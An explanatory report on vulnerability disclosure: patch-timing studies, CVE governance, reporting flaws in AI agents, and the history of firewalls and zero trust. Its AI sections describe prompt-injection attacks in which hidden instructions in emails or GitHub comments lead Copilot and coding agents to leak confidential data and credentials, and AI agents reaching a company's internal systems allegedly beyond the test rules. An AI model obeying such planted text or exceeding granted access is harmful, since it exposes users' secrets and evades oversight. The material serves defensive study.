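Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang published the best-known attempt to measure how disclosure affects patching in 2010. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq at the time. For each flaw, they estimated the chance that a vendor which had not yet released a patch would do so on a given day, adjusting for differences such as the flaw's severity. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. If a vendor had a steady 2 percent chance of releasing a patch each day, the average remaining wait would fall from 50 days to about 20.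 Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than others.

This is a large effect, but nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, used the study's figures for 2001 to 2003 to plot how long flaws went without a patch, and compared the curve with the popular belief that publicity speeds vendors up. A raw comparison like this could mislead if finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, because vendors would hurry to fix those anyway and private reports would look more effective than they were. The 2010 study adjusted for severity, so it is better evidence, but the published and unpublished flaws may still have differed in other ways.

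The study also measures what happens after publication, whereas a deadline is meant to prompt a fix before it. Project Zero's figures are more direct evidence of that effect. Google reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. The figures have no comparison group without a deadline, and makers may have become faster for other reasons. Still, both sets of figures are consistent with pressure from publication speeding up fixes, and it would be surprising if a credible threat to publish had no effect.

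### Does finding flaws make software safer?

Faster patches help only if finding the flaws was worthwhile in the first place. Rescorla's paper questions this. Suppose a well-meaning researcher is the first person to find a flaw. Publishing it leads to attacks on every machine that operators have not yet patched. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may never be any attacks. But a criminal may find the flaw later and use it secretly for a while, and after that it will become public anyway. Publishing therefore reduces the expected harm only if:

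chance of rediscovery × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, disclosing a flaw reduces total damage only if the chance of rediscovery exceeds 91 percent. If the two do equal damage, the chance has to exceed 50 percent. Rescorla deliberately made some assumptions that favour disclosure, such as that any later finder would be a criminal.

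Two researchers are more likely to find the same flaw in a program that has only a few flaws than in one that has thousands. Their discoveries will also gradually exhaust a small supply of flaws, but barely reduce a large one. Rescorla reasoned that if the supply were running out, the rate of new discoveries in a given version of a program should fall over time.

He tested this on the May 2003 edition of a public index of vulnerabilities run by NIST, the US standards agency. In four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) he found no statistically significant decline in the rate of discovery. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a product, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. FreeBSD, for instance,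 had only 39 flaws to analyse.

Readers of a cryptography mailing list raised two objections that June. Simon (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, wrote that in his experience the flaws he found were the ones others were likely to find, which would make rediscovery common. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Ariel Waissbein told Rescorla that the real benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds lasting solutions to whole kinds of problems. Rescorla's inequality leaves out this benefit because it covers only one flaw at a time.

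Ozment and Schechter answered with better data in 2006. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, and followed it through 15 versions over seven and a half years. NIST's index did not reliably record when a flaw had entered a program, so they went back through the source code to date each one. Of the 140 flaws, 87 had been there since the first version they studied, released in May 1998.

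Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In a statistical model that fitted the data, the rate fell from about one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. The model also suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws. But it took more than two and a half years to find even half of the old flaws that came to light during the study.

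Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may reflect waning interest. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD had shown no improvement, less careful systems presumably wouldn't either, but OpenBSD's improvement doesn't show that those systems improve too. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both became more secure with age, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

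On balance, finding and fixing flaws seems to make a well-maintained program safer, as long as its developers don't add new flaws just as fast. Rescorla's doubt still applies to software with a very large supply of flaws. Even OpenBSD still had some that were very hard to find. Provos added one in November 1998 that nobody noticed until an AI model found it in April 2026. He then got other models to find it too, which suggests that AI is making rediscovery more likely and so strengthening the case for disclosure.

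### A shared list with one sponsor

Rescorla counted 1,307 vulnerabilities added to NIST's index in 2002. By mid-September 2026, more than 67,000 CVE entries had appeared that year, and 96,000 were forecast for the full year (O'Flaherty, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, 2026). Security teams around the world now use CVE identifiers to work out which patches they need. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* describes the United States government as the only funder the programme has ever had.

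On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE would end the next day. MeriTalk reported that MITRE told the programme's board a break in service would damage vulnerability databases, security tools and incident response. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the list, extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension ran for 11 months.

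Accounts differ on how close the list came to stopping. Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, called it a contract administration issue, denied any shortage of funds and said the agency had resolved it before the contract lapsed. Government Technology reported that the contract did expire on the Wednesday. The service was not interrupted in either case, but its users learned with a day's notice that it depended on one agency's contract, a risk they had accepted largely by default.

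CISA and MITRE later agreed on a longer arrangement, and in January 2026 the board heard that there would be no funding crisis in March. Even board members could not see the terms of the contract, according to a summary by daily.dev. The European Union has launched its own database, but it is built on CVE identifiers, so it could not fully replace the CVE system if MITRE stopped issuing them.

The Institute for Security and Technology wants other countries to help pay for an international successor to the list, with more open governance. CISA opposes handing the list to private organisations, arguing that they would face conflicts between profit and national security. That concern is fair for a company but weaker for a body funded by several governments.

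Congress has considered writing CISA's role in the programme into law. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported in June on a plan to do this through the annual defence bill. Officials replied that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. In autumn 2026 MITRE still ran the list and CISA still sponsored it, according to the CVE Program's website.

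The quality of the entries is now a bigger worry than the contract. In September CISA published a plan to make them more accurate. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did not address how entries identify the affected software and because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to judge progress. A month later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the agency's vulnerability response, was leaving.

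Users also depend on a second US service, the National Vulnerability Database, which grew out of the index Rescorla used. NIST's analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, which many security tools need to match a flaw to a machine. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back this work, and thousands of entries piled up. By March 2025 it had returned to its earlier pace, but submissions had risen 32 percent in 2024 and the backlog was still growing. CVE had about 40,000 new entries in 2024. If the forecast for 2026 is right, that number has more than doubled since, and it's hard to see how analysts working entry by entry could catch up.

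## Do those rules work for flaws in AI agents?

Coordinated disclosure rests on four rarely stated assumptions: one maker is responsible for the product, the maker can reproduce the flaw from the finder's report, a fix removes the flaw, and users can then install a version they can consider safe. Some flaws in AI agents fit these assumptions well enough for coordinated disclosure to handle them, but many don't, especially when an agent combines one company's model with other companies' tools and a customer's own settings.

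### EchoLeak, a flaw that mostly fitted

In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. It would put confidential text into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser would send that text to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a paper that describes it as the first real-world attack of this kind on a language model product in general use.

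Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and announced it in June. The process took about five months, well over the 90 days that Google's Project Zero allows, but Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

The old rules worked here because Microsoft ran the assistant, controlled what it could read and could change it for everyone at once. But the fix blocked only one route of attack, and Copilot's underlying model remained vulnerable to prompt injection.

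### An agent with several makers

Suppose a small firm sells an agent that sorts bug reports. The agent runs on another company's model and uses a third company's search tool, and each customer decides which files and passwords the agent can reach. An attacker files a bug report with hidden instructions, and the agent posts a customer's password in its public reply.

It is hard to say whose flaw this is. The model followed the text, the firm put the text in front of the model, and the customer gave the agent a password it may not have needed. The finder may not know which model the agent uses. If the same text works on several companies' models, the finder has to contact all of them, and whichever company publishes first exposes the others. Ordinary software has this problem too. In 1988, intruders used a hole that Berkeley had patched and other Unix vendors hadn't, but those vendors at least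 knew they were shipping Berkeley's code.

Reproducing the flaw is also harder, because a model can respond differently to the same text. If an injection works one time in ten, a maker who tries it ten times has a 35 percent chance of never seeing it work. The maker would need 29 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The result also depends on the exact version of the model and how the user accessed it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave these details to a free-text box.

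A fix may not remove the flaw either. *ACaM* (2026) traced ways to attack AI agents and reported ten findings to the agents' maintainers. The study found more cases of indirect prompt injection than of any other flaw, and it concludes that this weakness "remains open by construction". A maintainer can stop an agent from posting passwords, but an attacker may then find another way to get them out.

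The firm also can't easily call any version safe, since the same version may be safe for one customer and dangerous for another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking. Other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic wrote in its bug bounty rules of May 2026 that the user who turns the mode on is responsible for this, and that it does not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. That position is defensible, since users choose the mode, but it means that a fully updated copy can still be dangerous.

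### Some flaws get a CVE, others a quiet payment

The CVE list can include flaws that consist of planted text. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of tools for auditing agents, lists several from 2026. In one, an attacker hides instructions in the introductory file of a software project. In another, the attacker supplies a coding standard that leads the agent to write database code open to SQL injection. In a third, an agent trusts the replies of an outside tool. The entries use older names for these flaws, such as "code injection", which are a little misleading but give administrators something to search for.

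However, makers don't always request an identifier. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, hijacked agents made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub by planting instructions in material on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. In one attack, he hid the instructions in a comment that the agent could read but people couldn't see on the page. He obtained passwords or access keys from each agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic rated the severity at 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100 in November 2025. GitHub first replied that it knew of the issue and couldn't reproduce it, then paid $500 the following March. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three companies issued a CVE or a public warning.

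Anthropic added a note on security to its documentation. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic pays $100 for a report that leads to such a note, which may explain the small payment for a severe flaw. But customers running an older version would have had little reason to reread the documentation, and their scanning tools can't flag a flaw that has no identifier.

The Next Web attributes the companies' silence partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing agent flaws. But Microsoft had issued a CVE for EchoLeak months earlier, and three flaws in one of Anthropic's own tools for connecting agents to code also received CVEs. The companies could have published a warning without first deciding what kind of flaw it was.

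### What 264 vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) has the best evidence on company policies. Piao, Li and Woods checked 264 companies from the market researcher Gartner's lists of AI products for any public way to report a flaw. For 96 companies, or 36 percent, they found none, not even an email address. Another 40 percent paid bounties. Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

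The policies that do mention AI flaws differ on which ones they accept. The table shows how many times Piao and colleagues found a policy accepting or excluding some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no permission to take | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
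| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept reports of flaws that have familiar results, such as data leaks, but are less willing when the problem is the model's own behaviour. Piao and colleagues see some logic in this, because a vendor should care about leaked data whether the attacker used SQL or a prompt. Many vendors whose policies don't mention AI probably take the same view. For example, the coding agent company Cursor has patched prompt injection flaws although its policy doesn't mention them.

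Jailbreaking is the clearest example of a behaviour that AI developers decline to treat as a vulnerability. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. Google reasoned that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour don't fit well in a bounty programme because nobody can fix them directly. GitHub was unusually explicit, writing that it accepts the low risk of some AI issues as a trade-off between security and usability.

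These vendors may still handle jailbreaks through other channels. Anthropic excludes them from its main bounty but takes reports by email, and it has run a separate programme for invited testers, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Google's point about the user's own session is reasonable for a chatbot that only produces text. The stronger objection is that an agent that can send emails or run code may harm people outside that session. One policy in the study sensibly covers any flaw where the model's output changes a victim's account or data, whatever the technique.

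Policies have also lagged behind research and real incidents. In 2006, researchers asked whether machine learning could be secure, and the public record of AI incidents goes back to about 2012. The earliest policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's in December 2018, which excluded the company's AI product. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copies a model, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of these attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

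Piao and colleagues found a much shorter lag for prompt injection, but one of their dates looks wrong. They say Asana, a maker of office software, published a note on prompt injection in 2020, two years before anyone used the term. The general trend is safer to rely on, with 70 percent of the policy changes concerning AI made in 2023 and 2024. Vendors may also have accepted such reports privately before they changed their policies.

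The study also compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents, but only 5 percent of vendors accept reports about such content. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates visible harms and misses attacks that companies handled quietly.

All of this describes policies up to August 2025. Meta, for one, has since gone further with its bounty for prompt injections against Muse.

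### Proposals for reporting, and who has adopted them

In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed three changes to how outsiders report AI flaws. Testers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared body would pass each report to every company the flaw affects.

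Longpre and colleagues published a working version of the reporting part, called FLARE-AI, in June 2026, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The person reporting a flaw says whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. The form then shows only the questions that apply. Six fields are compulsory, whereas the existing forms in their survey had between 7 and 53 fields in total. The person reporting can download the report or send it to any combination of developers, government agencies and incident databases.

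OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and MITRE helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have promised to connect their systems to it. But it was still an early demonstration in June, and there is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also can't make companies share what they learn. Longpre and colleagues found little sign that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw, and called AI flaw reporting "decades behind" software flaw reporting. That may be slightly harsh, since CERT/CC and the CVE list already take some AI flaws.

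Legal protection has made more progress, at least in written policies. Piao and colleagues found a promise of legal protection, usually called a safe harbor, in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI and 18 percent of the others. The disagreement is about who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argued that the most important condition of a safe harbor is that the company does not decide this alone, and named Meta and Anthropic as companies that did. It also asked companies not to close the accounts of good-faith testers. Two years later, Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester acted in good faith, although it promised to presume good faith when testers follow the rules.

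The need for reporting rules that suit AI was publicly known by 2024 at the latest. FLARE-AI, from 2026, may be a workable remedy, at least for getting reports to the right people, but no such remedy is in general use.

### What was Cathedral allowed to do?

A dispute in October 2026 showed how much can depend on a company's own judgement of good faith. Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and administration. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models, and that Cathedral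 ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers.

Cathedral says it followed good practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. It reported the flaws to Anthropic and the software's makers, and withheld the makers' names for security reasons. It presented the result as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced companies.

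Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but called it limited. The agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or the files that contain its models. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to its suppliers' software. Cathedral's figure of 12 hours is compatible with this if it counts from when the agents turned to the suppliers' software.

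The more serious disagreement is about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, not fully following the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done in Anthropic's systems. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reports his view that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His opinion is evidence that the finding matters, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules.

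Anthropic's rules, as they stood in May, could support either side. They let a tester exploit a flaw as far as is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. They also bar testers from reading communications stored on Anthropic's systems, except inadvertently, and Cathedral's agents reached internal messages. People can disagree about how much access is needed for proof, and a fast agent may open many files before a person can decide. The rules barely cover software that belongs to a supplier. Anthropic can promise not to sue, but it can't make that promise for the supplier. Without a detailed public log of what the agents opened, outsiders can't judge which account is right.

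Testers may face political trouble too. In June, Anthropic asked a prominent researcher to assess Amazon's concerns about the security of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the Trump administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". According to Axios, the dispute had grown into one about whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research.

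### When AI finds flaws in bulk

AI is also straining the older system by finding flaws in ordinary software. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that let an attacker crash a machine by sending it particular network packets. Provos, who wrote the bug, says having AI check a program costs from tens of dollars to a few hundred. He also reports that a model anyone can download was good enough to find flaws in another widely used program without help.

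Researchers at Mozilla felt "vertigo" when they ran Mythos on the Firefox browser's code, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026). *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes how researchers using a different AI system found 39 unknown flaws in Windows and reported them all to Microsoft. So far Microsoft has assigned 23 CVE identifiers and paid $203,000.

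Microsoft has staff to deal with such reports, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program that many products use to transfer data. In January 2026 he ended its bounty programme after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Anthropic guards against these by requiring a working demonstration and closing AI-written reports that turn out to be false or merely theoretical. Accurate reports are in some ways a bigger burden, because a maintainer can't just close them.

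They also create reasons both to lengthen and to shorten the 90-day deadline. Suppose a project can fix five flaws a week, and a researcher's AI reports 200 in one day. After 90 days the project will have fixed about 64, and the other 136 will become public without a patch. Fixing all 200 would take 40 weeks, but a deadline that long is risky if anyone with a few hundred dollars can find the same flaws. Finders can help by reporting the worst flaws first or sending a patch with each report, though someone still has to check the patch.

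The argument about closed lists has come back too. Anthropic initially gave Mythos to a limited group of partners, in a programme called Glasswing, and restricted what they could tell others about the flaws they found. Critics worried that a few large companies would have warnings that everyone else needed, which was much the same complaint that administrators who couldn't get into the Zardoz mailing list had around 1990. Anthropic then loosened the agreements, and Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that partners may now inform other companies, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public.

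Melissa Hathaway, who worked on cybersecurity policy for Presidents Bush and Obama, wants governments to take a larger role. Her 2026 article calls for urgent reform of responsible disclosure (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*). She blames the backlog of flaws on decades in which companies released software quickly instead of designing it to be secure. She wants governments, software makers, operators of essential services and response teams to coordinate large-scale patching, nationally and internationally, and to invest in software that repairs flaws automatically.

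This would help with the shortage of labour, the main bottleneck in the example above. Provos doubts that faster patching can be enough, because finding flaws now gets easier with more computing power while installing patches doesn't. He would keep patching, but put more effort into controls that limit what an attacker can do with any flaw, such as blocking a server's outgoing connections unless someone has approved them. By his own analysis, three such controls would have hindered about 65 percent of published breaches. His approach also suits AI agents better than Hathaway's, because faster patching can't help with a weakness like prompt injection, which has no complete patch.

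## Why did firewalls become the main defence, and where did they fail?

Provos prefers blocking connections to faster patching, and blocking has been the internet's main defence since the 1990s. A firewall sits between an organisation's network and the internet and blocks traffic the organisation hasn't chosen to allow. Perimeter defence means relying on this filter and trusting whatever is inside the network. It spread quickly because nobody had to repair the machines behind the firewall. Most of those machines therefore stayed insecure, which mattered more as attackers learned to get around the firewall, pass through it and eventually compromise the firewall itself.

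### How a firewall decides what to let in

The simplest firewall is a packet filter, usually a router with a list of rules. It checks each packet's source and destination addresses and its port, a number the receiving machine uses to pass the packet to the right program. Mail goes to port 25, for example, and remote logins used to go to port 23. The filter can also check for ACK, a marker that almost every TCP packet carries except the first one in a conversation. A packet without ACK is therefore an attempt to start a new conversation.

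*Firewall Gateways*, a chapter in Cheswick and Bellovin's *Firewalls and Internet Security* (1994), gives sample filter rules for a small company. The book's first edition sold more than 68,000 copies. In this simplified version of the rules, the filter applies the first one that fits.

| Rule | From | To | Port | ACK | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | The mail gateway | 25 | Not required | Allow |
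| 2 | Inside machines | Anyone | Any | Not required | Allow |
| 3 | Anyone | Inside machines | Any | Required | Allow |
| 4 | Anyone | Anyone | Any | Not required | Block |

Suppose a stranger tries to log in to an employee's machine through port 23. Rule 1 doesn't fit because this isn't the mail gateway, rule 2 because the stranger is outside, and rule 3 because the packet has no ACK. Rule 4 blocks it. When an employee opens a web page, rule 2 lets the request out and rule 3 lets the reply in. (The filter must also discard packets that arrive from outside with a forged inside address, or rule 2 would let them in.)

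Such rules are easy to get wrong. An administrator who wants to let employees send mail might allow all traffic to and from port 25 on outside machines. But attackers choose the port numbers on their own machines, so an attacker who starts a connection from port 25 could reach any machine inside.

Attackers can also put an ACK on a packet that belongs to no conversation. Rule 3 lets it in, and the response may help them map the network. To fix this, filters began keeping a record of open conversations, which the internet's designers had deliberately kept out of gateways. Ingham and Forrest's *Network Firewalls* reports that all major packet filters could do this by the mid-2000s.

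An application gateway runs a separate program, called a proxy, for each permitted service, and passes no packets directly between the two networks. An employee who wants a file from outside connects to the proxy, which makes its own connection to the outside machine and passes the file back. The proxy handles the service's commands, so it can log every transfer or limit transfers to certain people. Cheswick and Bellovin thought this design was likely to be far more secure than the alternatives, because an expert has to examine only a few programs. But each new service needs a new proxy.

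### One gateway instead of 1,300 repairs

Around the time of the Morris worm, a sweep of 1,300 machines inside AT&T's Bell Labs found that over 300 had at least one known security hole. An attacker who could reach ten of them, chosen at random, would have had about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one with a hole. Cheswick (1990), in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway*, blamed poor upkeep of workstations, saying that a professor or researcher would often install the operating system and then forget about it.

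Repairing those machines meant persuading hundreds of people to do work that wasn't their job, and to do it again whenever someone found another security hole. A gateway needed only one careful administrator. In the *Introduction* (1994) to their book, Cheswick and Bellovin presented the case for firewalls as a mock proof. All programs have bugs, and large ones have more, so an exposed machine should run as few programs as possible. Most machines run too many, so the proof concludes that the only solution is to put them behind a firewall.

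AT&T's first gateway ran neither of the two programs that the worm exploited, and the company's internal network escaped infection. Cheswick admitted that this was partly luck, because the network had a second, unguarded link to the outside, and the machines at its other end happened to shut down before the worm could cross. If the worm had infected the gateway, it could have spread to the machines inside.

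The replacement, which Cheswick described in 1990, used two machines. The outer one faced the internet, and AT&T stored nothing secret on it because its designers assumed someone might eventually break in. The outer machine could reach the inner one only over a private link, and only for mail, logging, and logins from people carrying a calculator-sized device that answered a random challenge. But files passing through both machines over TCP moved at about a sixth of the speed of files going straight to the outer one.

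Cheswick also saw that a gateway was not enough. AT&T's old gateway had left the company's internal machines untested, in his words "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". His team kept scanning those machines and pestering their administrators about security holes. He warned that employees could bring in infected programs, and that guarding the gateway was useless if the network had other, unguarded entrances.

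### From a laboratory to an audit requirement

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, turned its own gateway, designed by Brian Reid and engineers at its Palo Alto laboratory, into a product. On 13 June 1991 it delivered what was probably the first commercial firewall of its type to a chemical company. Avolio's 1999 history, *Firewalls and Internet Security, the Second Hundred (Internet) Years*, adds that Marcus Ranum then rewrote most of the code. In *A Network Firewall*, Ranum (1992) argued that connecting a private corporate network to the internet without a secure gateway was unacceptable, and pointed to hospitals, insurers and drug companies with secrets to keep.

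Others soon made firewalls cheaper and easier to run. In October 1993 Trusted Information Systems released a toolkit with its source code, and in 1994 Check Point replaced text files of rules with icons and a mouse. In December 1994 NIST's *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure* introduced firewalls to a general audience. Cheswick and Bellovin thought a large company would consider $30,000 of hardware cheap insurance for its secrets, though a university might not. Check Point's icons did not make the rules simpler, and Ingham and Forrest complained that buyers with no training still had to understand all the complexities of packet filtering.

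By 1999 Avolio was calling firewalls a "must have", which he welcomed, but also a "good enough", which he did not welcome. Auditors reinforced the reliance on firewalls. In December 2004 the major card companies issued a common security standard, PCI DSS, for businesses that handle card payments, and its first requirement was to install and maintain a firewall. The standard also required patching and other work on the machines inside, but it is much easier for an auditor to confirm that a firewall exists than to confirm that thousands of machines are in good order. At about the same time, Ingham and Forrest found that nearly every organisation connected to the internet had a firewall of some kind.

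### How attackers got past it

Cheswick and Bellovin set three design goals for a firewall: all traffic between the two networks passes through it, only authorised traffic gets through, and nobody can break into the firewall itself.

The first goal was already hard to meet when Ingham and Forrest wrote. They cited a hacker who had dialled in through a company's modems and attacked its firewall from the inside. Laptops and home working made such ways around the firewall common. An employee's laptop might pick up a malicious program while connected to the internet at home. The employee then opens a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that makes the laptop part of the office network. The firewall usually cannot read the encrypted traffic, and the organisation already treats the laptop as an inside machine. Ingham and Forrest warned that the whole internal network is then open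 to an attacker who controls the laptop. Carrying the laptop into the office has the same effect, even without a VPN.

The second goal failed because attacks began to arrive as authorised traffic. In the table above, rule 1 lets in an email with a malicious attachment, and rule 3 lets in a malicious web page that an employee has requested. Firewalls could do little about the ILOVEYOU email virus, or about Code Red, which attacked web servers that had to be reachable. Because most firewalls allowed web traffic, software makers also designed new services, including file sharing and remote control of programs, to travel as web traffic. A firewall that filters by port number can't distinguish these services from ordinary browsing.

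Insiders don't need to get past the firewall. Ingham and Forrest gave the example of a hostile employee who copies files to a DVD and walks out with it. They also noted that machines behind a firewall tend to become less secure over time unless someone keeps updating them.

Intruders usually do the most damage after the break-in. Machines inside a network often accept connections from one another that they would refuse from outside. If machine A trusts B, and B trusts C, an intruder on C can reach A even if A's administrator has never heard of C. The Morris worm had spread through trusted hosts this way. Cheswick and Bellovin therefore recommended internal firewalls between departments, and AT&T used them. Nextgov's *New firewalls defend the interior* (2000) describes a small company in Ohio that put firewall software on its internal servers after its logs showed hackers occasionally getting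 past the outer firewall.

### Checking every request instead

Bellovin, who helped to popularise the firewall, also designed an early alternative to the perimeter. In *Distributed Firewalls* (1999), he proposed that administrators still write one central policy but that every machine enforce it. Machines would identify one another by cryptographic certificates, which are hard to forge, instead of by their place in the network. An ordinary office machine, for instance, would accept mail connections only from a machine holding the mail gateway's certificate, so an intruder on a neighbouring machine could not exploit a flaw in its mail program. After a security flaw came to light, the company could issue new certificates along with the patch, and unpatched machines would lose their privileges.

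Bellovin, Ioannidis, Keromytis and a fourth colleague built a version of the distributed firewall the following year. Their paper, *Implementing a Distributed Firewall*, pointed out that a conventional firewall cannot filter traffic it doesn't see, so in effect everyone on the protected side is trusted. But the strongest form of the distributed design needed encryption software on every machine, which few organisations had, and it was still not in wide use in the mid-2000s.

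Derfler (1999), in *Don't Trust a Firewall*, quoted the security specialist Robert Moskowitz as saying, "Firewalls are dinosaurs!" In 2004 security chiefs from large companies founded the Jericho Forum, which argued that the boundary around a company was disappearing and that protection had to move to individual machines and data. Bellovin opposed discarding firewalls. Nine of the 13 advisories that CERT/CC published in 1998 concerned programs that mishandled overlong input, as fingerd had in 1988. Encryption doesn't prevent attacks on such programs, but a firewall stops most strangers from reaching them.

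Google showed that a large company could operate without trusting its internal network. It redesigned its network after attackers from China broke into it in 2009, and described the result, BeyondCorp, in December 2014. Employees get no extra access for being in the office. For each request, an internet-facing server checks who the user is, whether the device is a known company machine that meets security requirements, and whether the user may open the application requested. An attacker who steals an accountant's password also needs an approved device, and even then can reach only the accountant's applications.

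By then this approach, which checks every request wherever on the network it comes from, was known as zero trust. NIST published the US government's standard description in August 2020, and in January 2022 the White House gave federal agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet a set of zero trust goals. In a Gartner survey of security leaders in late 2023, 63 percent said their organisations had adopted zero trust fully or partly, but it typically covered half or less of their systems.

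Adoption was probably slow because zero trust requires much of the work that firewalls had let organisations avoid. An organisation has to list every machine, user and application, decide who needs access to what, and adapt or replace old software designed for a trusted network.

### The firewall as a way in

Cheswick and Bellovin's third goal, a firewall that nobody can break into, depended on keeping the firewall simple, but vendors kept adding features. Avolio reported that by 1999 firewalls were also checking users' identities, running VPNs, scanning for viruses and screening web addresses. Each addition was reasonable because the traffic already passed through the firewall, but it also put more code on the most exposed machine in the building, contrary to the mock proof of 1994.

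Edge devices and VPNs made up 22 percent of the targets where attackers exploited a software flaw, up from 3 percent a year earlier. These figures come from the 2025 edition of a large annual study of breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, covered in SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*. Organisations had fully patched only about half of the edge-device flaws in the study, and the median time to patch them was 32 days.

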